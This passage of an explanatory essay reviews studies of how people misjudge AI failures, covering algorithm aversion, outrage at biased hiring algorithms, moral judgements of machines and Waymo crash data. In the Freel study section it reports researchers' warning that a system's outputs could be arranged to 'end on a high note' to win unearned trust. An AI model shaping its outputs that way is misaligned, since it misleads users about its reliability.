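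The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids didn't differ significantly between participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams ($0.23) and those who had seen errors on complex ones ($0.25).

Projection did show up in other answers. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than errors on complex diagrams did. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI and had seen five errors bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. The average bid can also fail to show what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, with the same average as someone who noticed nothing.

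Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating how expected a machine's pattern of failures is from how easy it is to learn. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people have no trouble knowing when to use one. Failing on simple diagrams is unexpected, but it is as easy to spot as failing on complex ones, especially since participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with errors that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect an unclear pattern to put people off more than one that is only unexpected.

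Many real failures are unexpected and unclear because few users can see the pattern in a model's errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. If even trained consultants can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the diagrams' lesson that people can cope with strange failures may not apply to real ones.

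Bids also fell less than the tool's errors warranted. If the tool's record had continued, a chance to use it would have been worth up to $0.45 after one error in ten and up to $0.25 after five. Between those two cases, the value fell by 20 cents but bids fell by only 6. Bids were below the tool's apparent value in every group, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted that they could.

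### Carrying a belief to the next task

Most people use one chatbot for many kinds of work, so a belief they form about its grammar can affect how they plan a holiday. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and 7,200 decisions. Participants checked sentences for errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, ten times each, in varying order. Each time, they either answered themselves or let an AI do it, then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

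Participants carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over makes sense, because a system that does well at one task often does well at others, so the researchers are too strict in treating starting afresh as the rational choice. But carry-over was misleading in this experiment, because participants who went straight from pictures to grammar brought a good impression to the task the AI usually got wrong.

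New evidence corrected such an impression only slowly. Bayes' rule gives the amount each result should move an estimate, depending on how firmly the person holds it. If a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy is 70%, held as firmly as if it rested on four earlier results, a wrong fifth result should lower it by 0.7/5, or 14 points, to 56%. Participants typically moved about half as far as they should have, which here would leave the estimate at 63%. They could also be slow to notice that the AI was better than they thought. Those who believed the AI was more accurate were also more likely to let it answer for them.

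People also carry over beliefs about themselves to AI. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 people nine economic decisions, then asked them to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. In one, they had 100 tokens, and a stranger would receive two for every one they gave away. Participants gave 29 on average and predicted that the AI would give 33, but GPT-4o gave 64. In a game where cooperating helps the other player at one's own expense, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

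In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what the AI chose. People who gave away more expected the AI to give more. Regular users of AI predicted its choices no better than others did. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted what fellow participants would choose. Their predictions also leaned towards their own choices but were much more accurate, because other people are more like them than GPT-4o is.

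These decisions have no right answers, but a surprising choice is still a failure for a user who wanted something else. He and colleagues show that when users underestimate this mismatch, a better AI can do more harm. For example, a user's own rough guess might miss their ideal choice by 10 points, while an AI would miss it by 22. The user believes the AI's misses are half their true size, so they expect it to miss by 11 and decide to guess instead. If a new version misses by 18, the user expects a miss of 9, hands the decision over, and ends up 18 points off instead of 10.

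### How many failures people miss

The mathematics problems give a rough estimate of how much people undercount unfamiliar failures, at least for one old version of ChatGPT. On the problems people found easiest, participants expected it to fail about 10 times in 100, but it failed about 20 times. People rarely get these problems wrong, so most of those 20 are added failures. Participants foresaw about half of them, so for these problems *b*, the weight on added failures in the earlier arithmetic, is about 0.5, and step 3 holds.

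Yet step 4 doesn't hold for the problems as a whole. On the hardest ones, participants expected ChatGPT to fail about 35 times in 100, and it again failed about 20 times. They had underestimated its ability to solve problems that people can't. Across all the problems, they expected it to fail 20% of the time, and it failed 18%. The two mistakes nearly cancelled out, and ChatGPT felt slightly less safe than it was.

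Knowing the correct total number of errors doesn't help anyone decide what to check, as with the observer in the earlier arithmetic. Given 100 grade-school and 100 high-school problems from the experiment with Morgan, people would make 22 errors on the first set and 77 on the second. A supervisor who checked only the high-school problems would catch 78% of these errors. Morgan would make 34 errors on each set, so the same supervisor would catch half of them.

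People undercount failures most when nothing has gone wrong yet and the task looks easy, or when the system has just done something impressive. After they have seen an unfamiliar failure, they can overcount instead, as the parents who read about baby food did.

None of these experiments measured what people expect when the cause of a failure is one they would never think to consider. One example is the mole classifier's trouble with tilted photographs. Based on what she knows of people, a dermatologist who has just watched it classify an upright photograph correctly has good reason to be almost certain that it will also classify the tilted version correctly.

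## How people react once a machine has failed

A dermatologist who watches the mole classifier misread a tilted photograph will no longer be certain about it. She may stop using it, although it still makes fewer mistakes than she does. If most people react this way, a machine feels safer than it is only until someone sees it fail, and more dangerous than it is afterward. This is a serious objection to step 3 of the argument, because people who have learned of an added failure would overcount such failures.

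### Dread and unfamiliarity

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, partly to find out why some hazards frighten people far out of proportion to their death tolls. Paul Slovic, who led much of this work, summarised it in *Perception of risk* (1987). The ratings fall mostly along two dimensions. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and that they didn't choose to face. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect, and that scientists don't yet understand well. Nuclear power scores high on both dimensions, and bicycles score low.

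Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause more lasting alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people understand trains but take the reactor accident as a warning of worse to come. An AI system's added failures are unfamiliar almost by definition, so they could easily have the same effect as the reactor accident. Someone who learns that a classifier changed its diagnosis because a photograph was tilted may wonder what else could change it. In the earlier arithmetic, this person's *b*, the weight on added failures, would be above 1.

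Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI stood apart because it rated high on both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Malware, phishing and identity theft also rated high on dread, but participants thought they understood them.

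The answers to a simpler question weaken this apparent support for the objection. The researchers also asked participants to rate how risky each hazard was on a scale from 1 to 7, and participants rated generative AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky. For all seven hazards, participants who felt more dread also saw more risk, but how unknown a hazard seemed had little to do with how risky it seemed. So unfamiliarity may not be enough to make people overestimate a risk.

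The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this. Malware and identity theft are harmful by definition, but the questionnaire described generative AI as technology that produces text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Participants who pictured asking ChatGPT for a recipe had no particular failure to worry about. Since nobody knows the true size of the risk they were rating, the survey can't show whether their ratings were too high or too low.

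The two dimensions also fit some hazards better than others. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested nine of the characteristics that researchers usually measure. Fatal consequences and catastrophic impact always went with dread, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. This matters for AI, which *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes as a typical new, hard-to-control hazard. A single rating for "AI" averages over uses that people choose, such as chatbots, and uses they rarely or never choose, such as having a program read their CV when they apply for a job or being targeted by an autonomous weapon.

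### Algorithm aversion

The other half of the objection comes from experiments in which people watch an algorithm make mistakes. They then abandon it more readily than they would abandon a person who erred as much. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, gave this result its name.

In five experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do on the course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, either their own or another participant's. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were. Others saw a person's forecasts, both, or neither. In the first experiment, most participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, while most who had seen them chose the person. The model was more accurate than the people, but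 even participants who had seen it do better than a person were less willing to use it than those who hadn't seen its forecasts.

In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, Hidalgo concludes from these experiments that being open about a machine's individual mistakes might lead people to reject machines that would have helped them.

Later research suggests that the aversion is narrower than its name implies and is mainly a reaction to error. In a forecasting experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol (2017), people did not generally use a person's advice more than a machine's, but after receiving bad advice they cut back more on the machine's. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people who hadn't seen any errors often gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. The two large meta-analyses, by Qin, Lu and colleagues and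 by Zehnle and colleagues, don't isolate what happens after an error, because they combine many kinds of preference for or against AI, including those of people who had never seen the system fail.

People do not always stop relying on a machine that has failed. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues with an automated system that monitored an engine. Participants kept relying on the system even after it had failed catastrophically in the simulation.

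### How far trust should fall

Trust should fall when a machine makes a mistake, because the mistake is evidence about how often it makes them. The drop is an error only if it is larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. A fair observer need not lower their opinion of a person and a machine equally after the same mistake.

Suppose a clinic manager expects a new dermatologist and a new classifier each to misread 9.5% of moles. (The numbers are invented.) She thinks dermatologists are much alike, and that this one is equally likely to misread 8% or 11%. She gives the classifier a 90% chance of working properly and misreading 5%, and a 10% chance of having a serious fault that makes it misread 50%. Then both misread their first mole.

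By Bayes' rule, the chance that the classifier has the fault is now

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095,

or about 53%. The manager should therefore expect it to misread about 29% of moles from now on (0.53 × 50% + 0.47 × 5%). The same calculation for the dermatologist raises her expected rate from 9.5% to about 9.7%. A single mistake has tripled the estimate for the machine and hardly changed the one for the person, and the manager has made no error of reasoning.

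These beliefs are plausible. A dermatologist may make a mistake after a bad night's sleep, but a classifier's mistake may come from a flaw that affects every photograph of a certain kind. People who lose faith in a machine faster than in a person may be reasoning roughly this way.

Some participants in the study by Dietvorst and his colleagues chose the person's forecasts over the model's even after seeing the model do better. That choice was likely to give them worse forecasts, but it doesn't show that they thought the model erred more often. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti (2020) found that people tend to prefer whichever method seems more likely to give an almost perfect answer, even if it does worse on average. Someone could therefore know exactly how accurate the model is and still choose the person, in the hope of an almost perfect forecast.

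The experiments that compared people's reactions to a machine with its actual record, rather than with their reactions to a person, tend to find that people react too little. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants moved their estimates about half as far as each result warranted. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell by less than the tool's errors justified. So even people who judge a machine more harshly than a person can still be too lenient given its record.

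Freel and colleagues tested the effect of an error's timing, which an accurate observer should mostly ignore. They asked 364 people to work with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. For some, the classifier made no mistakes, and for the rest it made one, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last or a random one, and could be mild or severe.

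Everyone who saw a mistake saw the same record, 13 right out of 14, but their trust depended on when the mistake happened and how severe it was. It's reasonable to consider severity, since risk includes how bad the failures are. Judging by timing is harder to justify, unless participants thought the classifier was getting better or worse. The researchers warn that a company could arrange a system's outputs to "end on a high note" and gain unearned trust. They didn't compare the classifier with a person or test missed threats, which might provoke a different reaction from false alarms.

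### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

All of this concerns trust, but when a machine does something morally wrong, people also react with *outrage*, which is anger at the act, and *blame*, which is holding someone responsible for it. Both differ from perceived risk, because how strongly people react to a failure need not match how likely they think it is to happen again.

The best evidence that people react *less* strongly to a machine's failure is about outrage. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with nearly 4,000 participants. The idea for the studies came from a program Amazon developed to screen job applicants, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

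In most of the studies, participants read about an invented technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave each application between one and five stars and systematically gave women fewer. The two versions of the story were otherwise the same. These are the average ratings from three of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100:

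| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| It was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice motivated it | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

Differences in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. This fits the argument that people are less alarmed by the same harm when a machine causes it, because the machine lacks a human motive.

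The first 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more and found one with about 800. But they also found the difference in five further studies, which covered age and race as well as sex. The largest of these, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, found the smallest difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In that study the difference was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group that the algorithm had harmed.

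Bigman and colleagues tested whether the perceived motive causes the outrage by keeping the act the same and changing who had written the program. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human specialist and 5.52 for an algorithm whose makers were not described. It rose to 5.83 when the makers were a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when they were a company founded by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of men and women. People evidently infer a program's motive from who made it, even though rejected applicants lose the same jobs in every version.

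Another experiment complicates this explanation. Researchers told some participants that the algorithm was "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions, and told others that it was a supercomputer that calculates. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 against 46), but they were equally outraged by both (52). The researchers suggest that making a machine seem human also makes people more forgiving, which cancels out the effect of the perceived prejudice.

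The results on companies are weaker than the ones on outrage at the act. News of discrimination added less to participants' anger at the company that screened people with an algorithm, but they were already angrier at that company before they heard the news (24 against 11). Afterwards, their anger at the two companies was not significantly different (65 against 60).

The lower liability rating also needs careful interpretation. The researchers recruited only men for that study and told them that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. A man who doubts that a program has intentions may simply be applying that requirement correctly. American law also allows discrimination claims that don't depend on intent, but the researchers didn't ask about those.

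### From outrage to risk

None of these studies measured how often people expected the algorithm or the specialist to discriminate in future. The closest was a study of 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, which measured worry and concern as well as outrage. The employees were slightly less outraged by the algorithm than by the specialist (6.16 against 6.60 out of 7). Those who said they knew more about AI were even less outraged by the algorithm, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the difference. But worry and concern didn't differ significantly between the two cases, and neither did support for an internal audit or a public apology. The sample was small, but worry is closer to perceived risk than outrage is, and there was no sign that the algorithm's lack of a motive made much difference to how worried people were.

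The first row of the table is better evidence for the argument. In the story, the algorithm had systematically given women lower ratings, yet participants agreed less strongly that it had discriminated than that the specialist had. If people are slower to call a machine's unfair decisions discrimination, they will count fewer of its failures. Nine points on a hundred-point scale is a modest difference, though, and a score of 80 is still strong agreement.

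Lower outrage could also raise the actual risk. Anger at unfair treatment moves people to complain, boycott a company and demand a remedy, so a failure that angers nobody may last longer. It may also do more damage, because a biased program can mark down thousands of women where a biased specialist might mark down hundreds. But engineers can often correct a program more easily than a manager can correct a prejudiced employee, which is a decent reason to be less upset. Bigman and colleagues say they don't consider the lower outrage irrational.

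Bigman also co-wrote the poster by Surdel and colleagues, which reported the opposite, that people see *more* sexism behind an algorithm's act than behind a human's. Participants in both sets of studies judged discrimination that had already happened, so a difference between expecting and judging can't explain this conflict, though it might explain the one with Jago and Laurin. The eight studies on outrage are stronger evidence because they report the stories, samples and effect sizes, while the poster's abstract gives only the direction of the effect. Still, a single sentence about who wrote the program was enough to change people's ideas about an algorithm's motives, so different stories might well produce opposite results.

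### A falling tree and a stolen lyric

A much wider set of comparisons shows that the kind of harm affects how people react. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States short descriptions of events, randomly assigning each person to read about actions by a human or the same actions by a machine. Participants then judged, among other things, how harmful, moral and intentional the action was.

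In one story, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and kills a pedestrian. People judged the self-driving car's action as more harmful and less moral than the human driver's, although the pedestrian died in both cases. In another, an official or a computer system responds to a tsunami threat by trying to evacuate a town, and the evacuation fails. People judged the machine's decision negatively and the human's positively, and they wanted to employ only the human again.

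When the wrong was unfairness, however, people judged humans slightly more harshly than machines. They thought it worse for a human songwriter to plagiarise the lyrics of lesser-known artists than for a robot to do so. They were also harder on humans for bias in hiring and university admissions, which agrees with the studies on outrage.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People also tend to see a human's action as either fully intended or not intended at all, while they give machines a moderate amount of intention whatever happens. This can make them judge a machine more harshly than a human in some cases and more leniently in others. In a toy calculation, the judgement is harm, rated from 0 to 10, multiplied by intention, rated from 0 to 1, and a machine's intention is always 0.4. A fatal accident with a harm of 10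 then scores 0 for a driver who didn't mean it and 4 for a machine. A biased hiring decision with a harm of 5 scores 5 for a manager who meant it and 2 for a machine.

However, differences in perceived intention can't be the whole explanation. In the researchers' statistical analysis, they explained most of the result on fairness, but not the harsher judgement of machines that cause physical harm. The dread that Slovic describes might explain part of the rest, since people most dread fatal and uncontrollable harms.

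Results from short stories like these don't always hold up. An earlier study by other researchers reported that people blame a human for diverting a runaway train towards one miner to save four, but blame a robot for *not* diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people and the same questions, they found only a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction. They chose stories partly because most people will hear about robots' actions in the news rather than see them. That is a fair defence, but people reading a story already know that something went wrong and who did it.

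### When the person fails and the machine doesn't

Many machines now work alongside an expert, and either can fail. In September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues reported an experiment on how people divide their trust between the two. They asked 166 people to imagine being a patient while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none. In one version he checked his work against a reference book, in another he asked an AI system to check it, and in a third the AI monitored him continuously and gave feedback without being asked. He corrected every error, so the scan always succeeded. The researchers combined these results with those of their earlier experiment on academic advisers, which had 157 participants.

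Errors lowered people's opinion of the human expert on all eight measures. Overall trust in the expert fell from 79 to 68 on a scale from 1 to 100, even though somebody had caught every error. Among the 219 participants who had seen an AI system at work, the expert's errors lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI.

The researchers designed the AI in these videos never to make a mistake, so the result shows how people see a machine when a person fails. It isn't evidence that people readily forgive machines for mistakes. The researchers also caution that they analysed trust in the expert and trust in the AI separately. An effect that is significant for one and not for the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ, and nobody tested whether they did.

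More surprisingly, catching errors did not make participants trust the AI significantly more. Those for whom it found two mistakes that might have spoiled the scan trusted it about as much as those who only heard it confirm that everything was fine. Perhaps participants expected a machine to catch such mistakes.

The monitoring did improve the technician's reputation. Participants rated his expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI watched him continuously and at 4.61 when he used the book. Ratings did not clearly differ between asking the AI and using the book. The academic advisers' ratings showed no such pattern. A few participants commented that a technician who asks for a check might be unsure of himself, while automatic monitoring seemed like an ordinary safeguard. These patients could not judge the scan themselves, so they could not have noticed if the AI had approved a bad one.

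### What decides the direction

These studies can seem to contradict one another more than they do, because they measured different things.

| Study | What people rated or chose | What that measures |
|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues | How risky generative AI is | Perceived risk, but not after a failure |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Confidence in a forecaster, and which one to bet on | Trust and reliance |
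| Freel and colleagues | Trust in a classifier | Trust |
| Bigman and colleagues | Anger, prejudice, liability | Outrage, attributed motive and blame |
| Surdel and colleagues | How far sexism motivated an act | Attributed motive |
| Hidalgo and colleagues | How harmful, moral and intentional an act was | Moral judgement, which is close to blame |
| Kim and colleagues | Trust, and willingness to use the expert or AI again | Trust and intended reliance |

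Only one of these studies asked people directly how risky something was, and it didn't show them a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with parents is better evidence of how people perceive risk after a failure. Strange mistakes lowered the parents' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy more than humanlike mistakes did, as Slovic's work would predict.

How people react probably depends most on whether they notice the failure. People who watched a model or a classifier err became less willing to trust it, a reaction called algorithm aversion, and sometimes abandoned it for something worse. In the experiments with invented answers about films, people couldn't tell that the AI was wrong and kept accepting what it said, so algorithm aversion couldn't protect them.

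The kind of harm matters too, but in practice it is hard to separate from how visible the failure is. When a car kills a pedestrian, the death is obvious and the car is easy to identify. A woman whose application a program has marked down gets a rejection letter like hundreds of other applicants, and in the story about the technology company, it took an audit to find the pattern. An unfair machine is therefore likely to go unnoticed for longer than a physically dangerous one. When someone does find out, it is also likely to cause less anger than an unfair person would. No study here varied the kind of harm and its visibility separately, so it isn't clear how much each affects people's reactions.

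A news story usually describes one failure of a machine and leaves out the thousands of times it worked, which makes it easy to overestimate how often it fails. People who use the machine themselves also see its successes. Dietvorst's participants still abandoned a good model, but they had the information they needed to judge it.

If the classifier misses a melanoma because the photograph was tilted, the patient is physically harmed and may die, so people would judge the machine harshly if they knew. But the patient may not find out for a year, and her doctor may never connect the missed diagnosis with the tilted photograph. Until someone makes that connection, the clinic's staff have no reason to trust the classifier less. If a newspaper then reports the case, its readers may trust the classifier less than its error rate warrants.

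## Self-driving cars: failures removed, failures added and public fear

Driving is a better test of the argument than dermatology, because governments count crashes, the robotaxi company Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, and pollsters have asked people about self-driving cars for a decade. But people often confuse two kinds of automation. A *robotaxi* drives within a set area with nobody at the wheel. A *driver-assistance system*, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Its safety therefore still depends on a person who may be tired or distracted.

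### Drink, phones and sleep

Road crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Of those people, 11,904 (30%) died in crashes where at least one driver or rider had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, and 11,288 died in crashes that involved speeding. Some deaths are counted in both figures.

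The figures for distraction and fatigue are much less certain. Officially, crashes involving distracted drivers killed 3,208 people in 2024, or 8% of all traffic deaths. But NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) warns that this count depends on police reports, and some police forms have no field for distraction. It also cites an estimate of 10,546 deaths in 2019, from research that observed people as they drove.

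Fatigue is harder to count because it leaves nothing to test for after a crash. Federal statistics recorded 633 drowsy-driving deaths in 2023, but an analysis for the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) found more than 6,300, according to Safety+Health's *Advocacy group claims 'massive gap' in number of deaths*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024) used a statistical model to estimate that 17.6% of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver, and that these crashes killed about 6,000 people a year. Only 1.57% of ordinary driving is drowsy, according to GHSA's *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026). Drowsiness is therefore about 11 times as common in fatal crashes as in ordinary driving, partly because a crash can involve several drivers.

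Robotaxis could therefore remove many human failures. But these figures count crashes that involved a drunk or drowsy driver, including some that would have happened anyway. A robotaxi also removes only the faults of the driver it replaces, so one that replaces a sober driver can still be hit by a drunk driver in another car.

### The 94% claim

People who promote self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from an investigation of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) summarises. For each crash, researchers recorded a "critical reason", meaning the last event in the chain that led to the crash. They assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle fault in about 2%, and to the environment, such as a slippery road, in another 2%.

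Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) points out that the agency did not intend the critical reason to be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a hedge hides oncoming traffic at a junction and a driver pulls out in front of a car, the last thing to go wrong is the driver's decision. The crash therefore counts towards the 94%, even though cutting the hedge would have prevented it. The agency didn't always follow its own caveat. Vice found that a page on NHTSA's website about the benefits of automated vehicles presented the figure as the "one critical and tragic fact" behind their potential to save lives. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has told people to "stop with the 94%".

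The 94% figure is roughly right. The National Academies describe later crash data in which more than 95% of crashes involved human factors or human error. But automation wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those crashes. Nelson Law's *Statistically Significant*, a history of the figure, quotes NHTSA's breakdown of the drivers' errors: 41% were errors of recognition, 33% of decision and 11% of performance. A machine can also fail to recognise a hazard, make a bad decision or steer badly. If, out of 100 crashes, automation prevented 80 of the 94 attributed to drivers and added 15 of its own, the total would fall to 35. That 65% reduction would be a huge improvement, but it is smaller than 94%, and calculating it requires the numbers of crashes prevented and added, which the slogan doesn't include.

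### Stopped buses and closed roads

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as the law requires. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives the cars information in uncertain situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were still boarding. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

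The car had stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. The incident was partly a human failure, even though the system is supposed to remove the failures of human drivers.

People drive past stopped buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of such violations that school year, and that human drivers committed the vast majority. So passing a stopped bus is not strictly an added failure. But these counts don't show that Waymos do it less often than people, because Waymos make up a small share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group meets.

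Waymo's robotaxis kept driving around stopped school buses well after the company began correcting the fault. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* put the total at 20 incidents by early December 2025. According to School Bus Fleet, five violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had assured the schools that software updates were in place. On 10 December, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The incident on East Oltorf Street came a month later. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Many human drivers also reoffend, but here 3,067 vehicles shared the same fault.

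Roadworks have caused similar trouble. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. The 13 incidents involved no crashes or injuries. In Atlanta, residents complained about empty Waymos that repeatedly circled a cul-de-sac, apparently while waiting for a ride request, when a human taxi driver would have parked.

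Defant argues that such faults are easier to correct in machines than in people, because one software update can change thousands of cars. That is true, but the first update may not work, as happened with the school buses.

None of these incidents was a crash, so they don't affect comparisons of crash rates. The main comparisons also leave out freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened. A car that drives past children boarding a bus puts them at risk every time, but that risk doesn't appear in crash counts unless a car hits a child.

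### Crashes per million miles

The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymos drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

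Deciding what to count as a crash was hard. For most of that period, companies had to report any physical contact, even a scrape on the way into a car park, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they judged that 159 met, or might meet, this standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

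| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
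| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an uncertainty interval of 60% to 75%. Only three crashes involved cyclists, which is too few to show a difference in either direction.

The pattern fits the idea that robotaxis remove human lapses. Waymos rarely hit the car in front or crash on their own, as a driver who is texting or falling asleep might. They are hit from behind only 40% less often than human drivers, and the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. That makes sense, since a robotaxi can't prevent lapses by the driver behind it.

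Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern without using mileage, which most companies don't publish. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars from several companies with that of human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, between a fifth and just over half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

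More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Both rates are much higher than those from IIHS. Waymo counts any alleged injury, increases the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Yet the percentage reduction is almost the same under both methods, which makes it more convincing.

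Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Based on the published numbers, that means about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. An earlier, peer-reviewed Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

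These comparisons may overstate how safe a passenger is, because nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes (31 of 64) were empty, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between human drivers and driverless cars in how often a crash injures someone. In that analysis, 66% of human drivers' crashes caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless cars' crashes and 44% of those with a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an inflated airbag also fell by 82%. Empty cars therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

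The human benchmark also includes people who drink, text and speed. As Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, comparing Waymos with this benchmark shows whether they crash less than people do, but not whether they crash less than a careful person would. A benchmark for sober drivers would require the number of miles they drive, which nobody records.

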